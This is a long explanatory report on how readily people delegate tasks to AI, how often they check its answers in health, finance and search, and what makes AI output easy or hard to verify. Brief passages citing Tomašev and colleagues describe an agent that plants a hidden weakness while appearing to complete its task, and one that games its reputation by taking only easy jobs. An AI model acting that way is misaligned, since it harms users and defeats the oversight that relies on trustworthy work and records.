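All three of these surveys come from the United States. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about giving AI socially important roles. Willingness depended strongly on the role, and the researchers call the order of roles a "robust hierarchy". National levels of willingness also differed by nearly 30 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes and circumstances. An American percentage is therefore a poor guide to the level elsewhere, even if people in other countries would rank the tasks similarly.

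dig.watch's *People show growing comfort with AI for counselling and teaching* reports some figures from what appears to be the same survey. Across all the countries, 61% of people said they would be comfortable using ChatGPT for mental health support. In the UK 41% did, although the article's opening says "nearly a third".

People can be comfortable using a chatbot for support without wanting it to take over, so this majority is consistent with mental health coming last in the everyday survey. Even in that survey, 68% of answers about mental health tasks gave the AI at least a little to do. Pew's 46% is lower, perhaps because its question was about AI supporting people in general and its sample included many who dislike AI.

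### Letting an agent spend money

People become more cautious when an agent can pay for things. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index*, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but fewer than four in ten would give it access to their saved payment details. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had asked for. The share ranged from 34% of millennials to 65% of baby boomers. Visa gains if agents do more shopping, and SEON gains if people worry about fraud, so their agreement on where people hesitate is somewhat reassuring.

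The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned a more detailed study, *AI Consumer Research*, which surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026. Each person read about one of five financial tasks, in three versions that gave the AI progressively more freedom. In the first, the AI made suggestions and the person decided and acted. In the second, the AI could act, but only with permission each time. In the third, it acted alone under rules the person had set, and reported afterwards. The table shows how many said they would definitely or probably use each version.

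| | AI suggests | AI acts with permission | AI acts alone within rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| **All five jobs** | **36%** | **30%** | **20%** |

Willingness fell by 6 points when the AI could act with permission, and by another 10 when it no longer needed permission. Since everyone read the versions in the same order, some people may have rated the later ones lower because each went further than the last. Ruth's pension plan would fall under saving and investing, where 34% would take suggestions and 20% would let the AI manage the money by itself.

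People's willingness to hand over a task didn't match how easy the result is to check. They were least willing to let an AI move money between their own accounts, which anyone can confirm on a bank statement, and most willing to let it manage insurance, where a gap in the cover may stay hidden until they make a claim.

People were also less optimistic about mistakes when the AI had more freedom. For the version that only made suggestions, those who expected fewer mistakes outnumbered those who expected more by 20 percentage points. That lead shrank to 6 points when the AI could act with permission. When it acted alone, those who expected more mistakes were ahead by 13 points. Part of this shift may be because an AI that acts can go wrong in more ways than one that only advises, but people also seem to count on catching its errors when they approve each step.

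Their reasons for using the AI changed too. Saving time was the best predictor of willingness for the first two versions, but it fell to seventh out of eight for the version that acted alone, where the best predictors were feeling less stressed about money and expecting fewer mistakes. When asked what would make them more likely to use AI for their finances, 32% chose clear rules protecting them if something went wrong as one of their top three answers, and 30% chose a proven track record. Another 24% said nothing on the list would.

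People who had used AI were more willing at every level (48%, 40% and 28%). This suggests that surveys of AI users, like the one by Wheeler and colleagues, overstate the general public's willingness by a fair amount.

Even within the FCA's survey, willingness depended on how the question described the task. 36% would use a suggestion-only version, in which an AI looked at their accounts, income, spending or policies. But when asked in general terms whether they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, only 13% said yes and 70% said no. It would be hard for an AI to warn someone that a bill payment was about to bounce without such access. People may have thought mainly of the benefits when they read the description and of the risks when they read the general question. A bank that launched the service would probably have to ask customers to agree to the service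 and the data access on the same screen.

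## What do people hand over in practice, and how often do they check?

In surveys of willingness, people imagine an AI doing a task. Whether they use one also depends on things these surveys leave out, such as how soon they can see a doctor and what the visit costs. Evidence of actual use comes from polls about what people have done and from AI companies' records. Both show what people ask AI for much more clearly than what they do with the answers.

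### What people use chatbots for

Pew polled 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The size of the rise is approximate because Pew changed the question in between. About a quarter of adults used a chatbot every day.

About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of those with jobs used them for work. A quarter or fewer used them for fun, for making images and videos, for medical advice, or for diet and fitness information. Thirteen percent used them for news, 10% for emotional support, and fewer still for companionship. Six in ten adults also read the unrequested AI summaries that search engines put above their results.

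Company records show what people type without relying on their memory. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages to personal ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026. A language model sorts a million messages a month by topic, and Rijo (2026) reviews the results in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
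|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing, including translation | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Requests for information make up roughly another fifth, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*.

More people now use ChatGPT, so a falling share for writing doesn't mean that people delegate less of it. The drop in programming is also hard to interpret, because the data exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's separate coding agent. The topics don't show whether people now ask for things that are harder to check. Practical guidance, for example, covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness, some of which are much easier to check than others.

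OpenAI also separates messages that ask for information from those that ask ChatGPT to produce something. This resembles the distinction between taking advice and delegating, but the log stops when the conversation does. If Ruth buys the pension funds ChatGPT suggests without comparing them, the log records only that she asked. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decision-making is the largest category of work use in the US, at 21.6% of requests. That figure also measures only what people wanted help with, not whether they followed the answer, argued with it or ignored it.

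### Advice about money

Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,075 US adults by the pollster Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones. About one in five people who had looked for financial advice in the past year turned to AI. Only 3% of all adults had "a great deal" of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

These figures describe different groups, because the 3% is a share of all adults, including those who have never asked an AI about money. About three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI, so it's possible that nearly everyone who used it trusted it a little. Still, the survey shows that people will use a source of advice without trusting it very much.

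It also shows that people often don't use the source they trust most. About eight in ten adults had at least some confidence in financial advisers, but about a third of those who wanted advice went to one, while 73% did their own research online. Confidence in advisers was more than two and a half times as common as confidence in AI, but people were less than twice as likely to use an adviser as to use AI.

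Younger people who seek financial advice are now more likely to use AI than to see a professional adviser. About a quarter of Gen Z and millennial advice-seekers used AI, while 14% of Gen Z and 21% of millennials saw a professional. Among baby boomers, 7% used AI and 55% saw an adviser. The generations differ in many ways, including how much money they have to manage, but Fortune notes that younger adults often find advisers too expensive.

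### Advice about health

The most detailed evidence on health comes from KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, which polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. KFF (2026) found that 32% had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine. Some of those searches would also have produced an AI summary.

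| | Physical health | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used AI for it in the past year | 29% | 16% |
| Users who later followed up with a professional | 58% | 42% |
| Users who trust AI for reliable information on it | 69% | 62% |
| Non-users who trust AI for reliable information on it | 18% | 16% |
| Users at least "somewhat satisfied" with the answers | 92% | 85% |
| Users "very satisfied" with the answers | 19% | 27% |

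More people used AI for physical health than for mental health, which fits the order in the willingness surveys. But those who asked an AI about their mental health were less likely to see a professional afterwards. Combining both rows, about 12% of all adults asked an AI about their physical health and didn't follow up, and about 9% did the same for their mental health. The follow-up rates come from fairly small groups (407 and 234 people), so they could be off by 6 to 8 percentage points.

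Someone might follow up with a doctor without checking the AI's answer, for example if she goes because she is still ill and never mentions the chatbot. Someone else might not follow up because the question was trivial or the rash went away. The follow-up figures give a rough idea of how often a competent person had the chance to catch a mistake, which is probably an upper limit on how often one did.

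Errors are also harder to catch when people use AI to decide whether to see a doctor at all. KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI to help make this decision about their physical health. If the AI wrongly reassures someone, they may cancel the appointment at which the doctor would have found the error.

Young adults are the heaviest users of AI for health. Among those under 30, 36% had used it for physical health and 21% had used it without seeing a doctor afterwards, so nearly six in ten young users did not follow up. For mental health, young users were about as likely as users of all ages not to follow up, though young adults used AI for it more.

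Pew's June 2026 survey found a similar level of use. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and a quarter used them to work out what was causing their symptoms. Among chatbot users, half used them to work out the cause of symptoms, 44% to look up treatments and 39% to try to understand lab results (Pew Research Center, 2026).

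Among people who used chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not very helpful or worse. But helpfulness is a poor measure of accuracy, because a clear explanation of a lab result feels helpful as soon as someone reads it, whether or not it is correct.

### Why people use AI despite their doubts

Among KFF's health users, the most common major reason for turning to AI was wanting quick information or support (65%). Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable looking things up in private (36%), and having received test results before they could discuss them with anyone (28%). Only 18% said a major reason was that AI was as reliable as a health professional.

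Nineteen percent of users said they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% said that lacking a provider or an appointment was a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. The share who said they couldn't afford a provider was higher, at 32%, among users with household incomes below $40,000.

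Price matters to many people who could pay for a doctor's visit. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults, or nearly two-thirds of those who used chatbots for health, did so partly because chatbots were cheap or free. West Health and Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the past month, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026).

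Most of this evidence comes from people picking their reasons from a list, and people don't always know why they did something. A comparison between groups offers some independent support, since uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for mental health advice (30% against 14%). But KFF found no such difference for physical health, where cost ought to matter too. Uninsured people also tend to be younger, which probably explains part of the mental health gap.

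AI doesn't usually replace the doctor. More than half of the recent users in the same survey researched questions before or after an appointment (West Health, 2026). People with a doctor can often treat AI as an extra source of advice that the doctor can correct, but those who turn to AI because they can't see a doctor lack this easiest way to check the result. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that people without regular access to care trust AI slightly more than others do.

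People also use AI in ways that worry them. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded test results, doctor's notes or similar records, and 65% of those who uploaded them were also concerned about privacy. Most of the FCA's respondents refused in general terms to give an AI access to their financial data, but they too might share it when faced with a confusing bill.

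Emotional support shows a similar tension. Kikuchi and colleagues asked whether chatbots do more good or harm to people who use them for three common problems.

| People who use chatbots for | Do more to help | Do more to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% |
| Stress | 22% | 29% |

About three in ten weren't sure. Among adults under 30, 49% thought chatbots did more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 23% thought they did more to help. Yet younger adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support. The critics and the users may be different young people, or some may think chatbots are bad for lonely people in general and still talk to one themselves.

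Attitudes still help predict who uses AI, but they are a poor guide to how many people will. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. KFF found that users trusted AI far more than non-users did, although using it may have increased their trust. If a survey asked Ruth how much of her pension planning she would give to an AI, she might well answer "a little". But when she sits down to plan it, she is choosing between a free answer now, an adviser she can't afford, and putting it off for another year. People who say they would delegate little can therefore still use AI a lot when the alternatives are slow, expensive or unavailable.

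### What people say about checking

Frequent chatbot users generally say they check the answers. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them students in computing or engineering who used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Asked which outputs they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything.

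The same proportion, 67%, preferred to approve a chatbot's actions before it took them. The everyday survey by Wheeler and colleagues did not prompt people to mention checking, and fewer than 9% of answers did. The two groups differ, but how the question was asked probably matters more. It is easy to agree that you double-check, and a computing student knows that this is the right answer.

Many people also believe they can judge an answer just by reading it. In a second poll, conducted in May, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it less or never. This confidence doesn't show that they can, but KFF suggests it may explain why few people check what they read. However, KFF asked about checking only on social media, where 36% of users followed up with a health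 professional at least most of the time.

### What researchers see people do

Researchers see less checking when they observe people than when they survey them, at least when it comes to the sources a chatbot offers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had twelve undergraduates ask nine AI systems questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They asked the students to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but did not mention the references. The students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still typically rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

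Twelve students using the systems of July 2025 are too few to show how often people check in general. The low click rates also make checking look rarer than it was, because ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer. Clicking 12% of them would come to roughly one per answer, and one good source may be enough for a question about autumn leaves. That figure is an average, so some students may have opened several references and others none.

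Anthropic's *AI fluency index* provides larger-scale evidence from conversations with Claude. When Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a piece of code, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning. Perhaps a finished document looks as though somebody has already checked it. However, the conversations don't show what users did afterwards, and people often check a program by running it.

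The best evidence on checking outside the chat window comes from Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer to each already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

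Most people checked either every answer or none. 82 people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did for some. Whether people checked depended far more on their general habits than on the question, and they were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

The participants described themselves differently. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Another 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. People seem to have overstated how selective they were, rather than simply exaggerating how much they checked, since more than twice as many checked websites every time as said they always did. Six questions are too few to be sure of this, and some of the conditional checkers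 may have consulted other AI tools instead of websites.

The browsing records also show that clicks on references are a poor measure of checking. The chatbot always linked to its sources, but only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited came from those links. People who wanted to check mostly ran their own searches. The search button made this easy, and it is also sensible, because a chatbot that has misunderstood a question may well cite pages that support its misunderstanding.

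Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check other websites, whereas Pyae found no link between trust and self-reported checking. One possible reason is that Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, which would make a modest link hard to detect. Another is that Yazan's team measured trust only after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

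These people probably checked more than most users would at home. The researchers put a search button under every answer, paid a small bonus for accuracy, and told them that the extension would record their browsing. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may also have been unusually patient.

The searching did not clearly improve accuracy. People who visited more websites were no more accurate than people who visited fewer. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted them most, so the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion may be more accurate anyway. Half the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They checked about as often as the others but agreed more with its wrong answers.

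Some of the difficulty came from the questions. One asked which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot said Venezuela. Anyone who checked Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries would have found Venezuela ranked above Colombia, and might reasonably have concluded that the chatbot was right.

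## What makes a piece of AI work easy or hard to check?

How easy AI work is to check depends more on the task than on the checker's effort. Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can check a finished puzzle in a minute or two and be certain of the result. But someone who uses Wikipedia to check a chatbot's answer about South American plants could be careful and still end up with the wrong country.

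### Why a Sudoku is easier to check than an essay

A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each must contain the digits 1 to 9. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour, because the solver tries many possibilities and abandons most of them. Checking a finished grid only takes a quick look at each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and another to confirm that the printed numbers haven't changed. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer.

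In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Jason Wei (2025) describes many tasks that are easier to check than to do, but also some that are equally hard or harder to check. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Suppose an AI writes Ruth a history of her village containing 80 factual claims. At three minutes a claim, she would need four hours to check them all. If she stopped after 79, the last one could still be false, and even a complete check wouldn't reveal an important event that the AI had left out. Although the AI wrote the history in half a minute, the checking time is better compared with the time Ruth would have taken to write it herself, since she would have looked up most of those facts anyway. Checking the AI's version may therefore take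 no longer than writing the history carefully herself, but it removes most of the time saved by using the AI.

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of test cases for a program. Both take work to prepare, but afterwards anyone can use them to check any number of answers quickly. This helps most when many people attempt the same problem, whereas nobody is likely to prepare an answer key for the history of Ruth's village.

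### Where capable AI appears first

Wei also claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law". The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. According to Wei, this works best under five conditions:

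- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes only a few seconds.
- The checker can handle many answers at once.
- The score closely follows the quality of the answer.
- It is easy to rank answers from better to worse.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones meets all five criteria. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, has worked on this problem. If Wei is right, capable AI should appear first in areas like mathematics and programming, and later where people disagree about quality or have to wait years to see it. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder.

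As evidence, Wei points out that most tests researchers have set for AI were easy to score, and that AI has since solved them. But he also notes that hard-to-score tests rarely become popular. This leaves few of them for comparison, so the pattern supports his claim less than it first seems to. The reasoning about training is more persuasive than the list of solved tests.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole US economy. It used language models to score 17,951 job tasks on how well they suit reinforcement learning. Ease of verification was one of eight things the models scored, so the results can't test Wei's claim, but they do show which jobs it points to. Data entry, proofreading and payroll scored about 75 out of 100, near the top. Travel agents scored 72 and tax preparers 71. But being easy to check isn't enough to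 make a task easy for AI to learn. Dishwashers scored zero because software alone can't practise washing a plate, even though anyone can see whether it is clean.

The person who trains an AI and the person who uses it may differ greatly in what they can check. A company can train a system to prepare tax returns by comparing its output with returns that accountants have completed. A user has no such return for her own finances, so she can't easily tell whether the system missed a deduction. AI may therefore become very good at tasks that its users can't check, as long as somebody could check them during training.

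Catalini and colleagues argue that easy checking also shaped early demand for AI. The first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which, in their view, people could check in seconds. This seems right for images, but not for a chatbot's explanation of a lab result.

### Truth, time and hidden errors

Designing a logo, unlike solving a Sudoku, has no correct answer. Tomašev and colleagues call a task subjective when success is a matter of preference, and expect such tasks to need several rounds of feedback from a person. The result can still be easy to check, because people can tell at a glance whether they like a logo or a joke. Checking is much harder when people disagree about what counts as success, as they do about the results of psychotherapy.

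Even when a question has a correct answer, people may not learn it until much later. A user can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain the next day, but Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to suggest and years to test. Even over years, one person couldn't test the diet properly on themselves, because they would never find out how healthy they would have been on another diet. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an AI agent should lose some of its reputation when an error in its work comes to light long after the task was marked complete. This would help the agent's next customer more than the one who received the faulty work.

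Some errors stay hidden even when the result is easy to see. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although building one takes engineers years. But a layperson can only check what she can see, such as whether a photo she uploads appears, and she can't see whether the site stores her password safely. Tomašev and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent does exactly what it was asked and also plants a hidden weakness for someone to exploit later. Using the site more wouldn't reveal the weakness, because everything the user tries works.

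Whether an action can be undone affects when someone has to check it, but not how hard it is to check. For example, someone has to read an email before the agent sends it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend that when a reversible step fails, the system can give the job to another agent, but when the step is irreversible and the stakes are high, the system should stop or call a person. They also want agents to ask for explicit confirmation before any irreversible action, which helps only if the person can judge what they are confirming.

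### Handing over only what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a system should delegate a task only if the result can be verified precisely. When a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system should keep splitting it until it can check each piece with an available method. Mathematical proofs, or code that comes with tests, require little trust in whoever did the work. Open-ended research requires either a highly trusted worker or expensive supervision.

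Splitting a task into parts makes more of it checkable, but the part that remains hard to check may matter most. An agent could split Ruth's pension plan into looking up the funds' fees, calculating what her contributions would be worth at various rates of return, confirming the tax limits, and choosing how much risk to take. She could check the first three against published figures or with a calculator. The choice of risk would still be a judgement, and it probably affects her retirement more than the rest. The parts can also be correct individually but not fit together, as when a plan uses the right fees for one kind of account and the right tax limits for another.

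The proposal is a design for future systems, and Tomašev and colleagues don't report testing it. They also accept that for small, quick jobs with little at stake, arranging the checks could take more effort than the job is worth.

### Having something to check against

A Sudoku comes with rules that give every checker the same standard, but for much other work the person checking has to supply one. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, about what work they gave or would give to AI. Nine accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or more help than that. None would let AI draft the learning objectives, which set out what pupils should learn from the lesson.

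According to the researchers, teachers delegate work to AI when they have a standard for it, such as a textbook or a marking scheme, and can check the result against it. One teacher asked AI for a twelve-question test and found that only three or four of the questions matched the textbook. Without the book, he would have had no reason to reject the others, which may have been good questions on other material. He kept using AI to write tests and kept checking them against the book.

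A standard is little use to someone who can't apply it. Another teacher tried twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help, and succeeded only after first learning the topic from the textbook. Applying a standard also takes time. A mathematics teacher with classes of 50 to 70 students described losing a month of lessons to duties such as elections and polio campaigns. He expected teachers facing such a backlog to stop asking whether AI's effect was good or bad.

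This is some of the clearest evidence so far that people are more willing to delegate work they can check. The experiments and surveys on willingness to delegate showed little sign of this, perhaps because their participants didn't have to answer for the results. Teachers do have to answer for the tests they use, since a bad test becomes their own mistake once they give it to a class.

Even so, teachers did not always delegate work that could be checked against a standard. Quizzes have answer keys, but only one of the six government-school teachers would let AI do much of the marking, compared with four of the five in private schools. Those who refused mostly said that students expected to see the teacher's own effort. Farooq and colleagues acknowledge that teachers could also have checked AI-drafted learning objectives against the official curriculum, but the teachers kept that drafting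 for themselves too.

The claim that teachers *need* a standard before they delegate is harder to test. Eleven of the 13 teachers chose not to use AI to encourage students or support them emotionally. One who did accept a draft first typed in the student's circumstances, and the researchers count knowledge of those circumstances as a standard. If a standard can be anything a teacher can put into words, very few tasks lack one, and it's hard to see what would prove the claim wrong. The findings also come from a few interviews, and nobody watched the teachers check anything.

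### Judging a system by its record

When people can't check an output, they can sometimes check whoever or whatever produced it. A passenger who arrives unharmed in a driverless car learns very little about how risky the trip was, because she would almost certainly have arrived unharmed with a mediocre driver too. Data from millions of trips can show much more about how safely these cars drive.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. Waymo benefits from favourable figures, but an independent check of older data gave a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research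 organisation funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

An AI system's track record can be checked only if somebody records what happened. US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes, but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the other companies don't, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates.

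Comparing even Waymo with human drivers took a lot of work. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, while driverless-car companies once had to report a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot. The IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, which left 736 from all companies. They judged that a human driver would probably have reported 22% of those to the police. Counting all 736 would have made driverless cars appear to crash more than four times as often.

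Rare outcomes take a longer record to check. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles, but only 47 fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Deaths are even rarer, with Americans driving nearly 100 million miles for each fatal crash, according to federal data reported by InsideEVs. At that rate, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles, and equally safe cars would have roughly a 7% chance of having none. A record of no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore be only moderately good evidence that the cars kill fewer people.

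A track record is also useful only if the past cases resemble the next one. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Freeways are a clearer example. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, so most of its miles presumably come from ordinary streets. In November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so the crash figures would not include these incidents. The regulator learned about the danger by looking at individual mistakes.

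Finally, the system must stay much the same for its past record to apply. Sataua quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by earlier versions. Most updates probably make the cars safer, but the earlier miles can't show that.

Chatbots have handled far more cases than driverless cars, but the records of how those cases turned out are much worse. A translation app may have translated millions of letters without its maker finding out which translations misled the reader. The maker could hire translators to grade a sample, and Ruth could then choose an app that got 98 letters in 100 right, but she still wouldn't know whether it had translated her own letter correctly. She would also need to know how the maker chose the sample, because Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build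 a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs.

### Doctors and pilots

People trust doctors and pilots without checking their work, but others have already done some of the checking for them, so it may be fair to expect more of AI. Examiners tested the doctor before she was allowed to practise, and a court can order her to pay damages for negligence. Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit, partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes, and both pilots share the passengers' risk in a crash.

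Driverless cars have something close to a licence. California issues permits for particular kinds of road and can withdraw them. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. A general-purpose chatbot usually needs no such permission to explain lab results or recommend pension funds.

Giving chatbots the exams that doctors take would not fully solve this. An exam can cover only a small part of medicine, and it works for people because someone who can answer the hard questions can usually be relied on for the easy ones. If AI's abilities are as jagged as Wei expects, a system could get top marks and then make a mistake that no medical student would. An exam result can also become outdated faster for a chatbot than for a doctor, because a company can replace the model behind the chatbot overnight.

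A surgeon may have performed an operation only 200 times, a much shorter record than Waymo's. Because every copy of an AI model is the same, its maker could collect more cases in a week than a surgeon sees in a career, provided that somebody recorded the outcomes. But the copies also share the same faults, so one fault could harm everyone who asks the model the same question, rather than just one surgeon's patients.

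Liability gives whoever is responsible a reason to be careful even when the customer can't check the work. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to make money by insuring the results of AI work as well as producing the work. But someone still has to establish that the work was bad. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that people can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can find out whether it rained. Courts can also judge a doctor by whether she acted as a competent colleague would have, even if nobody can be sure what caused the harm. For AI, it is often less clear what competent work looks like and who should answer for it.

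Checking gets harder when one agent passes work to others. If Ruth's assistant gives part of a job to a second agent, which gives it to a third, it isn't reasonable to expect her to check the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at set points an agent should either accept liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask her for permission to continue. They also warn against putting a human expert in the chain just to take the blame for results the expert can't really control.

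Even good liability rules would protect Ruth better on some tasks than on others. If an agent books her into the wrong airport, the confirmation proves the mistake and she has a strong case for a refund. If her pension falls short in thirty years, she may not be able to prove that the agent's advice was bad.

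## Is checking keeping up in software and mathematics?

Software and mathematics have the best automatic checks of any field. Anyone can run a computer program right away, whereas nobody can try out a pension plan before retiring. AI's work in these fields can be checked, so if people fall behind on checking it, it may be because they have too little time or rely on checks that establish less than they seem to.

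### What a software test establishes

A software test runs a program on a particular case and compares the result with an answer somebody has written down. Suppose Ruth asks an AI for a program that counts the nights in a hotel stay, and she tests that a stay from 3 March to 5 March gives two. A program that subtracts the arrival day of the month from the departure day would pass, but it would give minus 28 nights for a stay from 30 March to 2 April, a case Ruth didn't think to test.

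Tests can also reject programs that work. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known measure of how well AI writes code, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a solution has to pass tests that the original program failed, to show that it fixes the problem, and tests that the original program passed, to show that it hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI warned in 2024 that many tests in an earlier version were too specific and could reject correct solutions. The new version is called "Verified" because people vetted its 500 problems for faults like this.

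The vetting missed many faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole set, had tests that rejected working solutions. Faulty tests are probably less common in the remaining problems, since OpenAI audited the ones it had reason to suspect.

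Despite the many faulty tests, the best system had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, so it must have passed most of them. A program can pass an overly specific test if it happens to work the way the test requires, and a model trained on the original fix is more likely to write such a program. OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had been trained on some of the problems.

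Code that passes good tests may still not be good enough to use. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to add to the official version and look after the code afterwards. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half. Four reviewers is a very small sample. The AI agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

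Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an AI's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests with criteria that maintainers wrote for each problem, such as whether the change follows the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and in November Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. FrontierCode's problems are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so stricter grading explains only part of the difference between 97% and 49%.

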